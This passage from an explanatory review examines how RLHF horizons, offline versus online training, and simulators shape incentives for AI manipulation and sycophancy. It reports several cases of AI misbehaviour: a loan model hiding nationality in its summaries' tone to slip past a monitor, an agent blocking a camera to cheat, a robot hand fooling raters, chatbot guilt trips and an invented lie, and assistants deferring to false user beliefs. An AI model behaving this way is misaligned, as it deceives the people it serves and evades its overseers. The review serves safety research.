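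The second task was to assess loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model rewrote each application without mentioning nationality, then made its decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, but under ordinary training the model learned to convey it through the tone of the summary, which the monitor missed. For one applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the model cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh, but wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income when she was listed as English. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect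 its decisions.

In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original project's stored results, in which ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases. MONA never cheated, and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

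That result used a perfect overseer, which had the correct long-term value of every move. Heath replaced it with one that learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best version still produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, since the runs lasted at most about 3,000 steps, versus roughly a million in the original. Because the agent rarely completed the task either way, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer prevents it.

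### What happens if the overseer waits for the outcome

Training that credits only one step at a time can still reward cheating across steps if approval is based on what happened next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each case and using the quality of its decision as approval for the summary. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to that tone.

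The same thing could happen with the business plan. Suppose a rater judges the chatbot's opening compliment only after reading the rest of the conversation. The person sounds delighted with every later answer, so the rater approves the compliment. Training still scores one reply at a time, but the score now depends on later turns, which the short horizon was meant to exclude.

This complicates the case for outcome rewards. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, ratings given after a simulated outcome made the assistant more truthful. Farquhar and colleagues reply that rating in hindsight helps against one-step problems like sycophancy but can bring back multi-step ones. They would keep approval independent of outcomes and help overseers judge single steps in other ways. Hindsight is riskier when the outcome is a person's later mood or loyalty, which earlier replies can affect, than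 when it is a fixed fact like a television's resolution.

Farquhar and colleagues place ways of producing approval on a spectrum. At the safe end, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so for many tasks the researchers prefer to let overseers predict how useful the action will be to the AI, without seeing what the AI does next. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole task and bases approval on the final result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

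MONA can't stop sycophancy within a single reply, because one flattering sentence can win approval on its own. In the programming task, the model could likewise cheat in one step by writing code that returned the expected answer to each test. Each step must therefore be small enough for an overseer to judge properly, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. MONA also removes only the reward for multi-step schemes, so a model could still carry one out because of habits or goals it acquired elsewhere in training.

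MONA can also reduce performance. Move 37, in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, looked like a blunder to experts but later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it, so a system trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think developers can usually detect and patch reward hacking. They suggest it for much more capable AI, or for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

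Ordinary RLHF with paid annotators looks a lot like MONA, because it credits one reply at a time and the raters are supposed to think ahead. It therefore offers similar protection against multi-step schemes and has the same weakness within a single reply.

### When the person being pleased can change

Lengthening the horizon can weaken the incentive to influence people as well as strengthen it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes three effects. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It also gives the benefits of influence more time to exceed the initial loss of reward. But it can also reveal later losses that a short horizon hides. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later, so a recommender with a short horizon shows it and one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding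 clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, according to the paper. After its 2025 update, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help for the same reason, or it could reward making users easier to satisfy.

The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one, he rates it −100 and becomes a conspiracy theorist, then rates each further one +100. The ratings cancel out over two steps, and their total is positive from the third. If a lasting change like Bob's lowers reward by *c* once and raises it by *g* on each later step, the influence increases total reward after more than *c*/*g* later steps. The paper proves a more general version of this result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to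 the first after switching.

Bob ends up sincerely satisfied, so checking his ratings for mistakes won't solve the problem. Designers have to decide which Bob's opinion counts, and each of the eight answers the paper considers has a drawback:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is fine if the person finally approves of it |
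| The person at the start | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and some bad influence can remain |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
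| One version of the person that the designers consider right | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system judged by the person's original wishes may still change those wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's main ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An assistant acting on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

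The paper compares standard RLHF for language models to judging at the end, because annotators rate a reply after reading it, and also to looking one step ahead. In Bob's case, judging at the end makes even a single step of influence worthwhile, because Bob approves of his conversion once it has happened. A short horizon therefore doesn't remove the incentive to influence people if the influence takes effect before they give their verdict.

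A better formula can't settle the matter by itself. Suppose the same numbers described swimming lessons, which Bob refuses at first but loves once he starts. Many people would be glad that something nudged him to try them. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the lessons and the conspiracy theories alike, so somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate. The paper expresses cautious optimism about this, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to do so.

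### Taking influence out of the reward

Some proposals keep the long horizon but try to stop training from rewarding changes to the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* groups two of them, both from 2022, under the fourth row of the table. One estimates how a recommender would shift its users' preferences and penalises the shift. The other, called path-specific objectives, leaves out the part of the reward that comes through changes in the user.

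In the simplest version of a penalty, training would maximise

$$\text{total rating} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{shift in the person's preferences}$$

where the shift is the difference from how the person would have developed without the system. Over the whole conversation, the flattering opening gained 0.8. If the compliment shifts the person by one unit, λ must exceed 0.8 to make it unprofitable. A good argument that shifts the person just as far would pay the same penalty, so a λ large enough to stop flattery may also stop teaching.

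A path-specific objective would instead use the later ratings the person would have given if the opening had left their trust unchanged. The flattering conversation then scores 3.9 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15.9, against 16 for the plain one, so training discourages flattery without needing a λ. The question about customers still gets credit for better answers later, because the benefit comes from what the chatbot learned. But an explanation that works by changing what the person believes would lose that credit unless the designers treated beliefs and trust separately.

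Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having no incentive to change people's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. A penalty that measures the shift from a person's original views can create an incentive to preserve those views, since a system could get more reward by keeping people away from evidence that would change their minds. Leaving influence out of the reward avoids this incentive, though the system may still change people as a side effect.

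Both methods also need an estimate of what someone would have thought without the system. Nobody can observe that for a person who has used it, and a control group shows only the average for a group. For people who have used chatbots every day for years, it isn't even clear what to compare them with.

### Multi-turn training by 2026

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues still described single-reply training as a widely adopted form of RLHF, and noted that it gives no incentive for actions that help only in later turns. Researchers had been developing alternatives for language models since at least 2024. Most of these require a conversation partner, and because conversations with people are slow and expensive, researchers usually have another language model play the user.

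Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight such environments, including travel booking and guessing games. One of their ways of assigning credit gives each turn its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later turns:

$$\tilde r_t=\sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r_j$$

Under this rule, the flattering opening could get credit for the higher ratings that follow. In one environment, PersuadeGym, the task itself is to change the simulated user's attitude. In the experiments, the method of scoring the whole conversation mattered more than the method of dividing credit among turns.

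Suh and colleagues measured the effect of the longer horizon. They trained a small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, in conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. Two language-model judges, which were given the user's goal, scored each whole conversation. When the assistant was tested with five different simulators, it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than an assistant trained on single replies. On a benchmark that grades only one reply, the two assistants scored about the same.

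The choice of simulator mattered more than how far ahead the training looked. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant 58% of the time. For an assistant trained with an ordinary language model told to act as a user, the figure was 51%, although that assistant had scored well with the simulator it trained with. So multi-turn training can teach a model to score well with a particular simulator without making it better with people. The same is presumably true of manipulation, since a tactic that works on an unrealistic simulator may fail on a person.

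Simulators have since improved. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained one at Meta on human conversations and 13 patterns of awkward but realistic behaviour, such as changing requirements halfway through. On a set of customer-service tasks, the same AI agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82% to 84% of users played by leading commercial models, which are too cooperative. Agents trained with the new simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested on each of nine unfamiliar simulators. The reward was success at the task, but in one version a "coach" also read the simulated user's private thoughts and advised the agent on what the user needed. This method can help an agent serve people well, but it would be just as useful for teaching the agent how to manipulate them.

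*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer to the business-plan example. Its simulated users produce private reactions and a rating after every reply, and these evaluations supply the reward for training an assistant over multiple turns. If a compliment increases the simulated user's trust and so raises later ratings, training that uses reward from the whole conversation can reinforce the compliment. It would not reward getting a real person to come back next week, because the simulated user exists only during the conversation.

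## Does training only on fixed data remove the pressure?

A model that trains only on stored data may still learn to manipulate people, because stored conversations contain plenty of manipulation by people, and some also show how well it worked. Unlike a model that trains on live reactions, though, it can't try something on a person and earn reward if it works, because nobody reacts to what it writes.

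Suppose a gym has kept records of 1,000 online chats in which members asked to cancel. In 900 of them, staff plainly explained how to cancel. In the other 100, they tried a guilt trip, such as "Your trainer will be so disappointed." One in five members stayed after a plain answer, and two in five after a guilt trip. The gym now wants to train a chatbot on these records.

### What each kind of offline training can learn

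The simplest option is to train the model to predict the text of the chats, as in pretraining. It will then write a guilt trip in about 10% of its replies, because that is how often staff did. It also learns to predict what members write back, so it learns that guilt trips often work. The training doesn't encourage it to use this knowledge, because its score depends only on how well it predicts the chats.

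The gym could instead choose good answers and train the model to imitate them. What the model learns about influence then depends on how the gym chooses. A manager who dislikes guilt trips can delete all 100 guilt trips, and the model will rarely write one. But if the manager keeps only the chats in which the member stayed, 40 of those 220 chats contain a guilt trip, and the model's rate of guilt trips rises from 10% to 18%.

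With DPO on stored comparisons, the model can learn which forms of pressure annotators like or fail to notice. It can't learn how members reacted unless the annotators knew about those reactions and took them into account.

A model can learn the most about influence from logged outcomes. The gym could train a second model on its logs to predict whether a member will stay, and use that prediction as the chatbot's reward. A guilt trip would score 0.4 and a plain answer 0.2. Training with β at 0.1 would then raise guilt trips from 10% of replies to 45%, and training with β at 0.05 would raise them to 86%, according to the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Without talking to any members, the chatbot would have learned what persuades them to stay, because the logs record what happened when staff tried guilt trips.

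None of these methods can establish whether an untried tactic works. Suppose the chatbot claims that the cancellation system is down until Monday, a lie that no employee ever told. The records contain no reaction to it. The predictor might still score it highly because it resembles other excuses, and training would then favour it on the basis of a guess. The records can also be misleading about tactics that staff did try. If staff saved guilt trips for regulars who were already wavering, the 40% reflects their choice of customers more than the effect of guilt.

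### Why staying close to the data can help

The other part of the safety argument is that offline training keeps a model near behaviour that people have already seen. A commenter in the 2024 LessWrong dispute said that offline methods work surprisingly well even with a badly chosen reward, and robotics experiments provide good evidence for this.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot on stored attempts to move forward without falling. They also trained it with the true rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by minus one. The robot often still hopped well. It often outperformed a robot that simply copied the data, and sometimes one trained on the true rewards. The researchers found similar effects with several algorithms and dozens of datasets.

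Li and colleagues explain this by how the algorithms treat gaps in the data. Most offline reinforcement learning is pessimistic, meaning it assumes the worst about situations the data don't cover. For example, in a small grid world, an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded attempts that touched the lava ended there, while attempts that reached the key continued. A pessimistic learner avoids places where the records stop, so it avoids the lava whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner does well if either the rewards are right or the data favour good behaviour.

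The gym has neither. It rewards the chatbot for keeping members, and its records include guilt trips that ended no differently from any other chat. Li and colleagues warn that when the data favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. They also found that broader data can make a learner more sensitive to a wrong reward. Their experiments didn't include language models, but the finding is discouraging for them because their training text covers nearly everything people write.

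### Fixed opinions and a changing model

A standard RLHF run fixes the annotators' comparisons but not the model's replies.

Christiano and colleagues tested this combination in 2017. Their usual method kept asking people for new comparisons as the agent learned, but in one variation they collected all the comparisons at the start and let the agent keep training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned from early play and captured only part of what mattered later. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

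Those agents started from scratch and had no penalty for moving away from a sensible starting model, so a chatbot should be less prone to such bizarre behaviour. For chatbots, new comparisons also have a drawback, because they give the model a chance to mislead live raters.

### Online and offline training on the same comparisons

DPO on stored comparisons still over-optimises, even though both the replies and the opinions about them are fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, models with a weak divergence penalty wrote their best summaries after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated sooner than the one with 6.9 billion. It also relied more on reply length, probably because length is an easy feature to learn, as compliments are.

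In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same comparisons for online and offline training. A large "golden" model labelled them in place of human raters, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For online training, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on those labels and used it to judge the policy's new replies. For offline training, they trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs. In both cases, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. But the online policy was generally better at a given distance, and its best results were higher on all four tasks.

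Online training may do better because it covers a wider range of replies. To test this, the researchers trained offline on everything an online run had produced, in random order. This helped on one dataset but made little difference overall. Training offline on replies from the finished online policy didn't close the gap, and neither did using a larger policy. The advantage seemed to come from training on replies from roughly the current version of the model, and slightly shuffling their order did no harm.

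The experiments also cast doubt on whether offline training stays close to its data. As in the moon-landing example, DPO can make both compared replies less likely and a third, which no annotator has judged, more likely. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred replies became less likely during training, most clearly in the offline runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also lists overfitting and a bias towards replies outside the data as weaknesses of DPO. It distinguishes these from exploitation of a reward model, which was so severe in its experiments that PPO did worse than DPO.

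*CroCo* (2026), a paper on training models across languages, also found that offline training worked better. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 and held that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper attributes online DPO's weaker result to a feedback loop in which the model learned to exploit the biases of its reward model.

These results fit together if online training is better at finding what its judge rewards. Tang and colleagues measured quality by the golden model's preferences, and their smaller judge had learned from that model. If the golden model had favoured responses with guilt trips, the online policy would presumably have written more of them and scored higher. Offline training is less effective at winning approval, which offers some protection when approval is the wrong target. Even so, online preference methods mostly reshape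 a model's existing behaviour, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026).

### Advertising text trained on old clicks

Meta has tried learning from logged outcomes on a much larger scale than a gym could. Its Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an advert's text. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama, a model for the tool, with a reward based on past click rates.

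Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several human-written texts for the same advert, keeping the picture and target audience the same. The researchers paired up these texts, each with at least 2,000 views, and counted the one with the higher click rate as the winner. Since only the text differed, they could attribute the difference in clicks to the wording. The gym can't isolate the effect of its guilt trips in this way.

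They trained a reward model on about 7 million of these pairs. It picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, only slightly better than chance. They then used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. After a while, the predicted score kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings to choose a version from before that point.

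For ten weeks in early 2024, about half of 34,849 American advertisers had access to AdLlama. The others had a model trained to imitate a selection of good adverts. Click rates were about 3.3% in the AdLlama group and 3.1% in the other, a relative increase of 6.7%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts than the others, which suggests they liked its text better.

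So a model can get better at influencing people without seeing anyone react to its own words. The data gave only a weak signal about past readers' tastes, but there were so many readers that it was enough. The reward model could also score new sentences, so AdLlama didn't have to copy any particular advert.

The test didn't show whether the model had learned to manipulate people, because a clear description and a misleading promise can both raise the click rate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clean signal. An advert that promised too much might get many clicks but few purchases. Advertisers also had to approve each text before Facebook showed it.

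The researchers call their method a single round of offline reinforcement learning. They suggest future versions could learn from how AdLlama's own adverts perform, which would let the model discover styles no advertiser had tried. They also propose similar training for customer support, with satisfaction scores as the reward, and for public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination.

### Learning from stored conversations

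Most conversations with chatbots don't end in a click or a purchase, but users often react in their next message. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* can also learn from these messages in old logs. For each token in the original reply, the training signal measures how much more probable the token becomes once the model has seen the user's reaction:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

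where *o* is the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. Once the model has seen the complaint, the extra words look less likely, so training makes them rarer.

The researchers applied this to 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 replies, all written by older OpenAI models. The open model Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller version's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but it got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding questions.

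Under idealised assumptions, the method maximises a hidden reward that represents what the users wanted. That is reassuring only if what satisfied them was good for them. A gym member might answer the guilt trip with "You're right, I'd hate to let her down." With this reply as guidance, a model could rate the guilt trip as more appropriate than before, and training would then reinforce it.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) restrict what a model can learn from a user's message. Their system first splits the message into parts. A part that states a requirement for any good answer to the original request, such as a factual correction, changes the model's default behaviour. Optional wishes, such as an analogy involving kitchens, go to a separate component that learns when to apply them. The system learns nothing from a request for an unrelated poem.

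The gym member's message would probably contribute nothing either, because it contains nothing that a good answer needs. Li and colleagues wanted to keep one user's preferences from becoming everyone's default, so any protection against manipulation is a side benefit. That protection also depends on the model that sorts the messages. If that model has learned the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a user who wrongly corrects the chatbot about this could change the default.

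### How repeated rounds become a slow loop

Datasets seldom stay fixed for long. Suppose the gym releases the chatbot that imitates successful chats, and this chatbot uses guilt trips 18% of the time. A month later, the gym collects the new chats, keeps those in which the member stayed, and trains the next version on them. If members react as before, each round doubles the odds of a guilt trip, so the rate rises to 31%, then 47%, 64% and 78% by the fifth round.

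Although each round in this example only imitates a fixed dataset, the result is much the same as reinforcement learning with retention as the reward. The model can't try new tactics during training, but it can once it is released. If one version happens to invent the excuse about the broken cancellation system, and it works, the next version will use it more often.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, people disagreed about whether to call this reinforcement learning. One commenter said that repeatedly training a model on its own highest-rated outputs counts. Another thought it depends on how people select the outputs. If they accept everything above a certain standard, the model never gets better than a typical accepted output. If the chance of acceptance keeps rising with the reward, the model eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward. The gym's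 selection is the second kind, because guilt trips are always twice as likely to be selected.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how often the data need refreshing. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often the current version of the model supplied new replies. They trained separately on chat, scored by a reward model, and on maths, scored by an automatic checker.

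| When the model supplied new replies | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Correct on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Only before training (offline) | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | – | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every step (online) | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Occasionally refreshing the data gave nearly all the benefit of online training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. With large enough batches, each update brings the model closer to its target, so its next batch contains more of the relevant replies and leads to a smaller error. The paper also notes that training only on offline data can reinforce the bad behaviour of the model that produced the data.

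Companies release new models much less often than this. The chat experiment lasted 1,500 steps, so refreshing every ten steps meant about 150 rounds, which would take a company with monthly releases more than twelve years. But each real round can include millions of conversations, and the gym example needed only five rounds. The main advantage of working in rounds is that developers can inspect the data before training on them. The gym could notice the guilt trips after the first release and delete them, if somebody looks and the gym is willing to lose the members that guilt would have kept.

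### Is imitation safer than RLHF?

If selecting for results causes the problem, developers could train models only to imitate good human answers, and some critics of RLHF argue for something like this. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano doubted that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation when the two models are equally useful. He called the question complicated, suspected that the differences are small, and said that it needs experiments.

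In the comments, Christiano conceded that an imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrator wouldn't do, while a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward. If no employee ever lies about the cancellation system, a chatbot that imitates them is unlikely to start.

The condition that both models be equally useful is crucial. A chatbot that imitates the gym's staff will be about as good as the average employee. To get better results, the gym might ask the text predictor for "a chat in which the member decides to stay". Guilt trips make up 18% of such chats in the records, so an accurate predictor would now write them 18% of the time, as if the gym had filtered the data. Christiano made a similar point about models that predict web text, arguing that asking one which action leads to a desired result is far less safe than training it to predict demonstrations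 made in a laboratory, and has almost all the difficulties of RLHF.

Other commenters were more worried about what goes on inside the model. One imagined a model trained by reinforcement learning to look truthful to a detector that reads its internal activity, and a second model trained only to copy the first one's outputs. Both would give the same answers, but only the first would have learned to fool the detector, so the commenter thought pure predictors would be easier to inspect. Christiano was sceptical of the broader idea that one kind of model "fights" its developers and the other doesn't, and said it felt like anthropomorphising. Another commenter pointed out that people with long-term plans wrote much of the text that predictors learn to imitate.

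The two models in this thought experiment are equally manipulative to someone reading their answers, but the difference matters to developers who want to catch the manipulation. Meta's test doesn't settle the dispute either, because AdLlama attracted more clicks than the imitator and was therefore more useful to advertisers.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a model that only predicts can influence the people who read its predictions. Researchers call this performative prediction. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which makes failure more likely.

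Suppose that when a model publishes a probability *p* that a small bank will fail within a year, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If the model's score is its squared error, the expected error is

$$(0.1+0.8p)(1-p)^2 + (0.9-0.8p)\,p^2 \;=\; 0.1 + 0.6\,p\,(1-p)$$

A 50% forecast is the only one that matches the true probability, but it also has the largest expected error, 0.25. Forecasting 0% or 100% reduces the error to 0.1, because the customers' reaction makes the outcome easier to predict. A forecast that causes a bank run therefore scores as well as one that prevents it.

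Training on stored records doesn't reward such steering. The banks in the records have already failed or survived, and the model's forecast can't change that. The same is true of next-token prediction, where the next word is already in the document. Steering is rewarded only if a developer publishes the forecasts, scores them against what happens afterwards, and uses the scores to shape the model. The developer could do this by training the model directly on the scores or, as in Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives, by keeping whichever forecaster has the best record.

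Retraining a model on new records can still change the outcomes it predicts, even if no version is rewarded for changing them. Suppose the model first learns from a period when nobody published forecasts and 10% of small banks failed each year. Publishing that figure frightens customers and raises the failure rate to 18%. The next version learns the new rate, and publishing it raises failures to about 24%. Over many rounds, the rate approaches 50%.

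## Do models learn to mislead paid annotators?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the first clear case of a system fooling its raters. A robot hand had to grasp an object, and people compared short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

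This was what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. But it is a single anecdote, with no figure for how often it happened, and the trick was easy to spot and fix. A misleading argument about a long document is harder to catch, and it can't be fixed by adding a visual cue like the white lines.

### Flattery in the assistants of 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for something similar in five chat assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and measured sycophancy in four ways.

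In the first test, the user asked for comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. In the second, the user challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In the third, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%. In the last, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often accepted this, although they could name the real poet when asked.

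Those assistants are long out of date, but Sharma and colleagues also studied the human comparisons behind such behaviour, and that part is less dated. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and then predicted the annotators' choices from those labels. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model's. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted that annotators would choose a reply, though more truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

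No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify an effect of that size. A reply that wins 56% of comparisons has a score advantage of 0.24. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training with β = 0.1 would multiply by 11 the odds of the model giving that reply over the other one.

To test what happens when truth and agreement conflict, the researchers wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing replies, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections came with no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing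 reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated wrong attributions and gave biased feedback more often. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this training began. The reward model was also trained partly on AI judgements about harmlessness, so its scores didn't reflect only annotators' preferences.

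### When preference training makes agreement more common

These mixed results make more sense in light of a formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with probability *p*. After ideal RLHF training, that probability changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{other}}\big)}{Z}$$

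where the two *m* terms are the averages of exp(reward/β) over agreeing replies and over all other replies, and *Z* is the average over both. In the Great Wall example with β at 1, the averages are 7.39 and 2.27, and *Z* is 2.52. Agreement therefore rises by 9.6 percentage points, from 5% to the 14.6% calculated earlier.

Since the formula averages exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 3. Corrections then score higher on average, at 1 compared with 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, light training with β at 2 reduces agreement to 45%. Heavier training, with a lower β, raises it to 52% when β is 1 and 85% when β is 0.5. A developer who tested for sycophancy after light training could therefore get a reassuring result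 that heavier training would reverse.

Counting how often annotators choose agreement over correction can be just as misleading. Agreement might narrowly win most comparisons but lose a few by a wide margin, and the average reward would then favour correction. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can fit the choices exactly, the effect of light training depends on the average log-odds of agreement beating correction.

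They then tested publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated and scored 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% the endorsing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of *n* replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

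Lambert mentions the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from prompt writers would produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent annotators, because the person who wrote a prompt is especially likely to share any misconception in it. They didn't test this, but if they are right, ordinary annotator feedback is safer in at least this respect.

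They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to keep agreement at its starting rate. In the Great Wall example with β at 1, this penalty would be 1.18. The remedy depends on reliably detecting when a reply endorses a false belief, and a model under training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Sycophancy that no annotator asked for

If a model is more sycophantic after preference training than before, the annotators may not be the cause. Recent work on open models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, shows why.

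*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. But human annotators hadn't chosen the preferred replies in the training data. In about half the training pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred reply and a tiny one wrote the rejected reply, on the assumption that the large model's would be better. GPT-4.1 helped choose the preferred reply in most of the other pairs.

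The large Qwen model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies reduced it to 0.6%. The replies looked innocuous. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 examples, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false correction. DPO had picked up a difference between the two models that wasn't visible in any single pair.

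*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem starts even earlier. The study tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pretraining to release. Base models already gave some weight to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and more if it supposedly came from a professor. They mostly didn't abandon an answer when a user objected to it. Every later version gave in to objections more often than its base model, including versions whose only further training was supervised fine-tuning.

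Preference training then increased sycophancy in some models and reduced it in others. OLMo 2 gave in to objections more often after each stage of training, whereas Tülu 3 did so most after supervised fine-tuning and less after DPO. Blank and colleagues also found a slight fall in Tülu 3 at that stage. Yao and colleagues think much of the earlier disagreement about where sycophancy comes from arose because researchers were measuring two different behaviours, deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving in to objections in conversation. Their tests used multiple-choice questions and at most one objection, so longer conversations could give different results.

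### A direct test on human evaluators

A model can be sycophantic without getting any better at fooling the people who check its work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at fooling these people. They used two tasks with known correct answers and what they described as a standard RLHF pipeline.

In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

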